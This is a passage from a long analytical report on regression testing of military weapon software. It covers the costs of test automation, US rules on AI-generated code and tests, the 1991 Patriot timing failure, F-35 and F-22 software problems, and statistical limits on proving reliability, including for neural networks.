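The board wanted the first programmes to move to automated testing during fiscal year 2020. The January 2025 guidebook adopts much of the same approach, with government testers reviewing tests as developers write them. But the "lessons learned" entries in its regression testing sections contain only a promise to add information later, so they don't show how well the approach has worked.

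Some weapon software now changes quickly. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert note that in 2024 the Navy updated Aegis, a combat system for warships, while a ship was at sea. They argue that the Pentagon can field such updates faster than it can test them, and that the gap is growing.

### What automation saves and costs

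Advocates of automation point out that scripts can run overnight and at weekends, cover more combinations of inputs than a person has time for, and repeat the same steps after every change. Simpson and Wisnowski add that automation frees human testers to explore the riskiest parts of the system. The Defense Innovation Board also says that finding faults early saves money, since a bug discovered late or after fielding can cost ten times as much to fix.

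Simpson and Wisnowski describe maintenance as often the most time-consuming and painful phase of test automation. Scripts stop working when the weapon software, the operating system or the test tool changes, and they find that changes to the tested system nearly always require changes to the automation. They advise programmes to estimate the return over one year and over two to four years before deciding whether to automate.

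Whether automating a test saves time depends heavily on maintenance. Suppose a script takes 20 hours to write and replaces a manual test that takes two hours per release. If upkeep takes half an hour per release, the script saves 1.5 hours each time and recovers the writing time by the 14th release. That is a little over a year with monthly releases, but three and a half years with quarterly ones. If upkeep rises to 1.5 hours, recovering the writing time takes 40 releases, or ten years at the quarterly pace. This calculation leaves out the value of extra nightly runs, which nobody would do by hand, so a safety test may be worth automating even when it doesn't save time overall.

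Limited hardware is harder to work around. A programme can rent more ordinary computers for a software-only suite, but it may have only two or three rigs with the real missile computer, and several teams may need them. Automation lets a rig run tests overnight, but each simulated flight still takes just as long.

Tests can also mislead when their expected results are copied from a faulty baseline. Suppose the approved version of a gun's software stops firing 0.2 seconds after the operator releases the trigger, but the requirement allows only 0.1. If the script's author copied 0.2 from the baseline, the faulty version passes every night. When a programmer corrects the delay, the test fails and the correction looks like a regression. The tester then has to check the requirement to decide which version is right, which is the work that copying was meant to avoid. Other code may also have come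 to depend on the delay. The Department of Defense warns that software often relies on another module's erroneous behaviour, sometimes without anyone knowing.

### Code and tests written by AI

AI tools can now write both the software and its tests. The main US rules on this are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect in September. The instruction covers embedded software as well as office systems, but exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use.

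The instruction requires teams to automate testing as far as practical and to give developers and testers feedback with every code change. It also requires operational testers to accept automated results as evidence if the results are validated and realistic enough. This partly addresses the board's complaint about late testing.

Code from an AI tool counts as "unverified input", and teams must review it for safety implications and subtle bugs. AI-written tests must go through the same or similar review and security testing as hand-written code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test the software.

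The approval rule depends on someone recognising that a change is safety-critical. If an AI tool had written the wheel-sensor patch and the team had classed it as maintenance, the rule would not have required a person to approve it. The general review would still apply, but the instruction does not explicitly require a human to do it.

There is little public data on how much weapon code AI writes. One indication comes from the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, where developers use an internal AI service to protect sensitive code and weapons data. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, the division's software modernisation lead, Leroy Mrozowski, estimates that teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. His estimate covers only one organisation and doesn't measure how many faults were in the code that the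 teams kept, but it suggests that writing code faster with AI moves a good deal of work to reviewers and testers.

Schmidt and colleagues describe early AI tools that generate test cases from requirements and could quickly produce dozens of scenarios. But they say testers bear the burden of making sure that a change recommended by a language model is secure and reliable.

Tests that an AI tool derives from the code have the same weakness as results copied from a baseline. A tool given the faulty wheel-sensor routine might write a test that expects the held value to start at "no weight". The faulty routine would pass that test, and any version that fixed the fault would fail it. Code.mil's *Testing Play* therefore advises developers to base tests on requirements, not source code. A tool that started from requirement 114 might check that no release command appears at power-on. The September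 instruction does not require developers to separate tests from source code in this way, or to use a different model to write the tests.

According to Code.mil, AI-written regression tests also often miss the conditions that led to the original bug and similar bugs in other modules, and they often fail to check whether the repair dealt with the cause. Human reviewers are supposed to catch these omissions, but they will have less time for each test if the number of tests grows.

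AI tools can also choose which tests to run. In one of Code.mil's examples, a developer asks for under 15 minutes of tests from a 45-minute suite. Such a selection may be sensible, but it is not safe in Rothermel and Harrold's sense, because it could omit a test whose output would change. To compensate, Code.mil recommends running the full suite at night and having people ensure that mission-critical paths are always tested.

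That backup works well on ordinary computers. On a single hardware rig, running 3,000 simulated flights instead of 1,000 would take 50 hours, so the full suite could no longer run every night.

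## Weapon software that failed after changes

Weapon software written entirely by hand has failed in service because nobody ran the right test, or because people released it with faults they knew about. The best documented case is the failure of a Patriot air defence battery in 1991. Updates to the F-35 fighter have repeatedly broken functions that used to work, and F-22 fighters turned back on their first flight to Japan in 2007 because of a condition that testers had apparently never tried. Investigators and reporters traced none of these faults to a learned component.

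### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), traces the failure to a timing error in the battery's computer.

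After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks for it. It draws a window, called the range gate, around that point and ignores everything outside it. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time since the last detection.

The Patriot computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100...), as a third is in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated that cutting the fraction off after 23 binary places makes it too small by one part in 2 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. Each tick therefore lost about 0.00000009537 seconds.

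The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. That is 360,000 seconds, or 3.6 million ticks, and 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 comes to 0.3433 seconds. GAO calculated the effect for several running times:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
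| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO mentions elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, but the difference hardly matters. Israeli data showed the gate shifting by 20 percent after eight hours. A Patriot loses its target when the shift reaches 50 percent, which would take about 20 hours. At the same rate, the shift after 100 hours would have been 250 percent.

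### An improvement that programmers only partly installed

Skeel noticed that a slow clock should not have caused this. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are short by almost the same amount, the error cancels. If the pulses come at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds, the old conversion gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567. The interval is still one second to within a millionth of a second, in which time a Scud travels about two millimetres.

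According to Skeel, a wartime update stopped the timing errors from cancelling. Programmers had added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers didn't add it to all of them. The computer could then subtract a truncated first reading from an accurate second one: 360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds. It looked for the Scud where the missile would be a third of a second later, more than half a kilometre too far along its path.

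If Skeel is right, Dhahran was a regression in the strict sense, because a partly installed correction made the weapon worse. On his account, the older software was wrong everywhere by the same proportion and would have kept the Scud inside the gate after 100 hours. GAO describes only the loss of precision and does not mention the partial update, while Skeel credits "further inquiries" without naming anyone. His account is still more convincing, because GAO's figures are hard to explain if the errors cancelled.

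A short test would not have caught the fault, because five minutes after start-up the range gate was off by only about half a metre. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay at one site for only a few hours, so testing long runs would have seemed odd.

A regression test would have caught the fault by replaying one simulated Scud track twice, first with the clock near zero and then with the counter set to 3,600,000, and checking that the gate fell in the same place relative to the missile both times. If the test equipment can preset the counter, the test doesn't require a 100-hour run. This is a metamorphic test, like the rotated-target test in the gun example. Comparing the update with the pre-war version at the same clock setting would also have exposed the fault.

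The result of a test would also have depended on its oracle, the criterion for passing. A test that checked only whether the Patriot tracked the Scud would have passed after eight hours, because the missile was still inside the gate. A test that allowed the gate's centre to move by no more than ten metres would have failed within two hours. Statement coverage would not have helped, because every conversion can run in the first moments of tracking.

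### Two weeks' warning

The Army learned of the drift before the attack, when the Patriot project office in Alabama received the Israeli data on 11 February. Its officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for so long, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not use the data to calculate when a Patriot would stop tracking altogether, although a drift of 20 percent after eight hours implies 50 percent after 20 hours.

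On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero, so telling crews to restart every few hours would probably have been enough.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. GAO reports that Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports, citing Army documents, that the tape carrying the software was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to reach Dhahran from elsewhere in the country.

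The Army had also modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict with little data from its own batteries. US commanders did not use their portable recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their recordings revealed the drift. GAO mentions an endurance test only among the project office's later steps. Even with the gate in the right place, the battery might have missed, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

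### F-35 updates that broke working functions

The F-35's software problems have been less dramatic but have recurred for years. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in January 2020 that software changes "often introduced stability problems and adversely affected other functionality", according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s weapons tester has concerns about the F-35’s new software development* (2020). The programme had adopted a form of continuous delivery, with an update every six months.

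DOT&E repeated the finding in more detail in its report for fiscal year 2020. The programme planned four builds of a version called 30R04 and needed 12. It sent one of the early builds to combat units, which found multiple faults. After the final build went out in July 2020, operational testers found eight more deficiencies, two of them in Category 1, the most severe class. The programme never released the next version, 30R05, to the field.

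The number of open deficiencies fell only slightly, from 941 in April 2018 to 871 in October 2020. But Category 1 deficiencies fell from 102 to 10 over the same period, so the software improved in at least one important way.

A later assessment, DOT&E (2024), found that new versions still often destabilised functions delivered in earlier versions. By then the programme had lengthened the cycle to 12 months, without much success. Its next update, 30R08, was meant to be the last for jets with the older computers. In February 2024, operational testers stopped testing it because of two Category 1 deficiencies and poor stability.

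DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the office's account of fiscal year 2024, records four Category 1 deficiencies in the 30R08 software between March and May 2024. Many of them affected functions that had worked in earlier versions. The following year's account, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, lists 17 deficiency reports on the same software, six of them in Category 1, and again many concerned functions that had previously worked. In both years the office took this as a sign that integration and regression testing had been inadequate. It did not give an exact count of the regressions.

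The testers found these faults before 30R08 reached ordinary squadrons, but they found them late. The programme had planned three builds and a release in March 2023. By the end of September 2025 it had made at least 13 builds, and more than 45 months after the first test flight it still had not released the software. DOT&E noted, however, that the most recent build was more stable.

The office's 2020 report attributed the number of problems found late to limited laboratory and flight capacity and poor initial quality. Officials had not accredited the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots fly simulated missions against modern threats, for the two versions before 30R08, so testers used real aircraft instead. To check that one update had not damaged weapons integration, they had four F-35As each drop a laser-guided bomb on a fixed target. The test succeeded, but a programme can't repeat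 live tests like this every night.

### The F-35 in 2026

The newest F-35s have faster computers and displays, a package called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). The first task was to make the existing functions run on the new hardware, which should be well suited to regression testing because the older jets supply a baseline. But the software was so unstable that developers switched off combat functions the older jets already had. In July 2024, a year after deliveries should have started, the US services agreed to accept jets in this state, which pilots could use for training.

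In June 2025 Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, believed that it had completed the updates needed for combat and that only one capability remained to be validated, according to Breaking Defense (2025). DOT&E, however, judged the latest TR-3 software unsuitable for dedicated operational testing and expected that testing to start with the next version. At the end of September 2025, 158 of the 812 F-35s delivered to the US services had the new hardware, and none of these was capable of combat.

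AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* reports GAO's finding that TR-3 had slipped three years, to 2026. The wider upgrade was more than $6 billion over budget. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) summarises readiness figures that GAO published in June 2026. The share of time that F-35s could perform all their assigned missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed the latest drop partly to new jets waiting for software and partly to parts shortages and corrosion.

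*F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (Ceder, 2026) reports that senior officers praised the aircraft's performance in combat. This is compatible with the test office's findings. About four fifths of the US jets had the older computers in September 2025, and a pilot can fight well with a stable old software version while the next one is delayed in testing.

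### The F-22 and the date line

In February 2007, F-22s left Hawaii for Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment and had to turn back. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), the official account, confirms that a software issue affected the navigation system. The Air Force corrected it, and ten aircraft reached Japan about a week later.

The detail about the International Date Line comes from the press; Johnson does not mention it. Time reported that the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code had no instructions for handling the line, and that Lockheed Martin produced a patch within 48 hours. The Air Force declined to discuss the date line with FlightGlobal for security reasons. Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007) adds that pilots tried restarting their systems without success and followed tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. An Air Force general called the problem "a minor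 issue".

The claim that the fuel systems also crashed comes from a retired general's interview on CNN, not an official finding. Many outlets repeated the plausible explanation that the date line caused the failure, but the Air Force did not confirm it publicly.

Press accounts differ on the mechanism. Time pointed to the change of date, while iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* pointed to the change of longitude, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east. Longitude could cause trouble if a program stores west as negative and finds the distance travelled by subtracting one longitude from the other. An aircraft that flies from −179.99 to +179.99 degrees has moved 0.02 degrees, or about two kilometres at the equator, but the program would get 359.98 degrees, almost the whole way round the Earth.

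One simulated flight from Hawaii to Japan, with the clock and position advancing as they would in flight, would have covered both explanations. Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester until 2005, told Government Executive that it was "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything" on such a complex aircraft. He was right, but anyone following NASA's advice to test boundary conditions would have made the 180-degree meridian a priority for an aircraft that was going to deploy across the Pacific.

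None of these accounts attributes the F-22 failure to a recent update, so it may not have been a regression. The fault could have been in the software from the beginning, in which case engineers could have rerun the existing test suite after every change for years without a failure.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Cause | Closest case | How well the evidence supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
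| Missing test | Patriot after a long run; F-22 crossing 180 degrees | Well for the Patriot, though no list of its tests is public; less well for the F-22, because the Air Force never confirmed the cause |
| Test not rerun | F-35 functions that had worked before | Partly: DOT&E infers weak regression testing but does not name the tests |
| Unrealistic test environment | F-35 laboratories | DOT&E documents the shortcomings but ties no particular failure to them |
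| Known fault accepted to meet a deadline | TR-3 jets with functions switched off | Well: the services agreed to take them so that delayed deliveries could start |

The second row is the least certain. If an F-35 function worked in an earlier version, someone must have seen it work, probably in a test or flight. Perhaps nobody repeated that check before handing over the new version, or perhaps engineers repeated it in a laboratory where the fault did not appear.

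F-35 sensors use data files to recognise radars and other threats. In 2020 each test line in the laboratory that checks these files had eight high-quality channels for simulating enemy radar signals, although the programme's own analysis had recommended 16 to 20. Some of the equipment could not feed signals to the sensors as they would arrive in the open air. The programme had also cut funding for flight tests of new files. A file could therefore pass every laboratory test and still cause the aircraft to mistake one radar for another over a crowded battlefield.

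The Patriot fits more than one row because it lacked a test for long runs and, from 11 February, also had a known fault. Officials misjudged how long crews would leave the system on, and the correction arrived too late. Nobody had accepted the fault to meet a deadline.

Automation mainly addresses one of these causes, the skipped test. It can't make a laboratory more realistic or stop officials from accepting a jet with known gaps, although with a clear list of failed tests they would at least know what they were accepting.

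### Missing records and missing rates

Case reports overrepresent failures because people seldom write up successes. If a nightly test run catches a fault in a missile's safety software, a programmer fixes it the next morning and no outside body investigates. The F-35 bomb drop is a rare public example of a weapon regression test that passed, and it appears in one line of a long assessment.

Secrecy keeps both failures and successes out of public view. The Pentagon released the 2024 F-35 assessment only with redactions, and POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* describes the test office's report as highly classified. Some events are never recorded. When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. DOT&E found that the maintenance database could not log these resets automatically and that pilots had often failed to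 report them, so the official reliability figures do not include them.

Deficiency counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on how much testing each version gets. A version with 17 reports may be worse than one with five, or its testers may have flown three times as often.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because that requires knowing how many functions testers rechecked as well as how many had broken. If ten of the 17 reports on 30R08 were regressions, the rate would be 2.5 percent for 400 rechecked functions but 0.25 percent for 4,000. DOT&E publishes neither the number of regressions nor the number of functions rechecked. One bad Patriot update among the six wartime changes also doesn't mean that a sixth of such updates are dangerous. Investigators examined that software because 28 people had died, and the US batteries had no recorders, so faults in the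 other updates could easily have gone unnoticed.

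## What repeated tests can show in theory

The Patriot and F-35 records give no failure rate, but one can instead ask how much a passed regression suite could show even if everything went well. That depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what engineers assume about the software change. Those assumptions are harder to defend for a retrained neural network than for a patch.

### Four assumptions behind a pass

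When the patched bomb interlock passes its test, the engineers have seen one simulated aircraft keep its bombs while parked. They conclude that the patch has left the interlock safe. To get that far, they have to assume that:

- the change has limited reach, so it has not damaged functions that nobody retested
- the same input always gives the same output
- a reliable oracle exists, so wrong results show up as failures
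- one case stands for others like it, so a test with two bombs on board also covers four

For the interlock, engineers can check much of this by reading the code, but for a network the assumptions need some other support.

### How far a change reaches

In *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025) reviewed 122 studies relevant to robots that use ROS, a common software framework. They argue that traditional regression testing relies on the effects of changes staying local, which fails in autonomous systems because a small change can spread through perception, planning and control. They classed 88 of the studies as traditional software testing, so research on the learned parts is still fairly thin.

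Sculley and colleagues (2015), drawing on their experience at Google, wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that "changing anything changes everything", because training mixes all of a model's inputs together. Suppose a network uses heat, shape and speed to judge whether a vehicle is military. If developers fit a better heat sensor and retrain the network, it may rely more on heat and less on shape, so its answer can change even for a vehicle whose heat reading is the same as before. Sculley and colleagues say the same applies to changes in the training settings or the choice of data.

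Taken literally, the slogan is an exaggeration. In the earlier example of a retrained classifier, 40 of 1,000 answers went from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, and the model did neither better nor worse on the other 930 pictures. But nobody could have named those 70 pictures in advance. For the wheel-sensor patch, by contrast, an engineer could list the 140 tests that ran the altered routine and skip the rest.

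Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, measured how much one retrained part can affect a whole system. They simulated robots that complete a task in four phases, each with its own learned module. In one task, two arms had to fit a peg into a hole. Including one unusually good module changed the success rate of the whole chain by up to 52 percentage points. Swapping only the module for the reaching phase raised success by as much as 55 points in some cases and lowered it by as much as 59 in others.

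The researchers also looked for ways to decide with less effort whether an update was acceptable. Measuring how differently the modules behaved did not identify the one that mattered. Testing each module by itself worked better. Over 48 updates, it agreed with the reference verdict 75 percent of the time, as often as rerunning the complete task did. This is encouraging, but it is a measured result from one simulated task. Rothermel and Harrold could prove that their selection method for code would keep every relevant test, but Qin and colleagues point out that no such guarantee is available when the change is in the weights.

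A defender of learned components can reply that changing one part of hand-written code can also break another, as when the wheel-sensor patch damaged an interlock that its author had not touched. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is normal for software. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, but software lacks this continuity and fails on particular combinations of events that may look ordinary.

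It was never safe to assume that a change to software would affect only part of its behavior, but engineers can do more to enforce that limit in conventional code than in a neural network. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting separate functions on separate hardware, or using the processor to protect each program's memory. Developers of a neural network can hold most of the weights fixed and retrain only the last layer, but every picture still passes through that layer, so any answer could change.

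### Why a learned policy has no table of moves

The 2012 US directive required testers to check for changes in the state transition matrix, which can show how far a software change reaches. This check works because a programmer chose a few states, such as search and track, and wrote rules for moving between them. A learned policy is a network that turns sensor readings directly into actions, such as turning or firing. Nobody gave it a list of states, and it may have none that correspond to words like "search".

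A tester could try to make a list by dividing the readings into bands. If the policy uses ten readings, including range, bearing and speed, and the tester divides each into 100 bands, there are 10²⁰ states and about 10⁴⁰ possible moves between them. Checking a billion moves a second would take around 3 × 10²³ years. Even then the list would be unreliable, because two readings in the same band can lead to different actions. Some policies also have internal memory, which adds hundreds more numbers to each state.

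Programmers can put a learned policy inside a hand-written set of modes, and many weapons will probably work this way. The matrix of modes is still worth comparing after every update but, as with the identity check, retraining can change what the weapon fires at without changing any cell in the matrix.

### Whether the same input gives the same output

A frozen model is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so engineers can run it deterministically and get the same output for the same picture every time. Run this way, it is more repeatable than hand-written code with a race condition.

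A small exception arises because computers round their results, and the order of additions can affect the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Processors that split up a network's calculations may add numbers in different orders, which can change the network's answer when two classes have almost equal scores. Engineers can deal with this by fixing the order and testing on the weapon's own processor.

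Tests are harder to repeat exactly when the model's output affects its next input. If a simulated drone turns a hundredth of a degree further on one run, its camera sees a slightly different scene, and the difference can grow. Some simulators also give different results even when nothing has changed. Testing on recorded images avoids both problems, but it can't show where the drone would have flown.

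### The oracle problem and metamorphic tests

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. A written requirement supplies the right answer for the interlock, but people have to label each picture for a classifier, and two analysts may disagree about a blurred vehicle. A policy that steers a drone around trees is harder still to judge, since dozens of routes may be acceptable.

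Regression testing usually treats the old version's output as correct, but developers retrain a model because they want some answers to change. In the example with 1,000 pictures, a comparison with the old model would show at least 70 differences, 40 of which are improvements. Someone still has to look at the pictures to find the 30 new errors.

Metamorphic tests, like the rotated-target test for the gun software, help because they need no labels. If a tester makes a picture of an ambulance 5 percent brighter, the software should still classify it as an ambulance. If a tester mirrors a scene from left to right, a drone that swerved left should now swerve right, provided nothing else about the drone favours one side. A script could make 20 variants of each of 1,000 unlabelled pictures and run 20,000 checks overnight.

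Metamorphic tests only partly replace an oracle. A network that labels every ambulance a truck at every brightness passes the brightness test. If the relation being tested is true, a failure means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the test doesn't identify which. The relation can also be false. If the picture is darkened enough, the ambulance's markings disappear, and "unknown vehicle" may be the right answer. Metamorphic tests are therefore best at finding inconsistent behaviour, which is still valuable because a retrained network could become less consistent without losing overall accuracy.

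### When one case stands for others

A tester can test the interlock with half-full fuel tanks and skip other fuel levels, because the code never reads the fuel gauge. Grouping cases like this keeps a test suite manageable, and for code, a written rule usually justifies the groups.

Testers of a classifier tend to group pictures that look alike to people, but the network may not respond to the same features. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a different answer. A model may also have learned to recognise ambulances partly by the roads in its training pictures. If so, testing it on 500 pictures from one city would tell testers little about how it would perform in a village.

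Testers can avoid this assumption by picking cases at random from real use. No single case then has to stand for others, because the sample as a whole represents the conditions the weapon will meet, just as a pollster's random sample represents the voters.

### From passes to a failure rate

Suppose a classifier has a probability p of mistaking an ambulance for a target each time it encounters one. If testers pick n encounters at random and independently, the probability that the classifier gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ.

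If p is 0.003 and n is 1,000, this comes to 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A classifier that bad would have only a 5 percent chance of passing every test. So after 1,000 passes and no failures, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3 percent. For any other number of trials, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives approximately 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996.)

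The table shows what this means on a single hardware rig if each trial is a simulated flight lasting a minute:

| Trials, all passed | Failure probability below, with 95% confidence | Time on one rig |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 weeks |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.7 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take around 47,000 trials. If the developers fix the fault that caused the failure, the count strictly speaking starts again from zero, because they have a new version.

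This holds only for cases that testers pick at random from real use. Engineers instead add a regression test to check a requirement or a boundary value, or because the program once failed on that case. Passing 1,000 such tests therefore does not support a failure rate of 0.3 percent or any other figure. Running the suite for 30 nights produces 30,000 passes, but if the program is deterministic and hasn't changed, the last 29,000 add no information.

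A suite of chosen tests can be much better than random sampling at finding faults. Suppose a release button jams at power-on once in a million flights. A random sample of 30,000 flights would almost certainly miss a software fault triggered by the jam, while one test that simulates the jam would find it. A programme needs chosen tests to find known kinds of fault and random trials to estimate how often the weapon will fail.

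Tests can also easily fail to be independent. A thousand video frames from 20 flights may be closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, because a network that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a conservative bound. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that the 2022 paper found that even small departures from independence can have a significant impact.

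Testers can also use a test set that is deliberately harder than real use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) divides the cases into types and writes the overall failure rate as a weighted average of the rates for each type. Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1 percent of vehicles in clear air and 2 percent in smoke. If half the tests involve smoke, the expected failure rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05 percent. If only a tenth of real encounters involve smoke, the rate in use is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 percent. An upper bound on the failure rate from the harder tests is therefore also a safe bound for real use. But the testers have to know which conditions are harder, and they still have to sample at random within each type.

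### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

The target for a critical system on a large civil aircraft is much stricter than any in the table, at fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't excessive. Even if it met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

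In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for the first failure would take about 1.14 million years on one unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units running at once. They added that one failure is too few to give a satisfactory statistical result, so a proper test would take longer.

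Butler and Finelli also examined several apparent shortcuts. One is to record how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs and extend the trend. They tried this with published data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of those would take 340,000 years at normal running speed.

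Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern of diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Early testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults rarely cause one. In a study they cite of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

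Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Neural networks trained on the same pictures would probably also tend to fail on the same inputs.

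Faster testing helps in one situation, when a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million years shrink to 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Some weapon functions act rarely enough for this to be relevant, though testing a missile flight takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

Littlewood and Strigini analyzed the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in. If the assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100, a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000.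 Without strong evidence from other sources, an assessor who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

Weapons may not need to meet the civil aircraft figure. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements, because a simpler and safer design might do worse against an enemy. But even a modest target can be impractical to verify by testing. Suppose an air force has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year and wants to expect fewer than one accidental bomb release in 30 years. The fleet will fly 9 million hours in that time, so by the 3/n rule the interlock would have to run for 27 million hours without a failure, which is more than 3,000 years on one rig. Showing that a classifier errs less than once in 10,000 encounters is far more practical.

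Statistical testing is useful in that more modest range. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants that avoided this problem by never assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

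### How much evidence carries over to a new version

If every update reset the count to zero, a weapon with monthly releases could never build up much evidence. Salako and colleagues report that IEC 61508 comes close to this, since it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider the rule too strict because small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so experience with the old version should count as some evidence for the new one.

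In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked what an assessor may claim about a new system that is probably, but not certainly, at least as good as the old one. Their method takes the few beliefs the assessor can justify and finds the highest failure probability consistent with them.

In the simplest case, the old system is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. If it is worse, nothing limits how much worse, so the worst-case calculation assumes that it fails on every demand. The expected failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009, about 100 times the old system's.

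A few tests are enough to rule out anything that fails every time. The next table is for an assessor who is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and, as before, 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. In the last column, the assessor also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the old system has no faults.

| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case failure probability | With a 50% chance that the old system is faultless |
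| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

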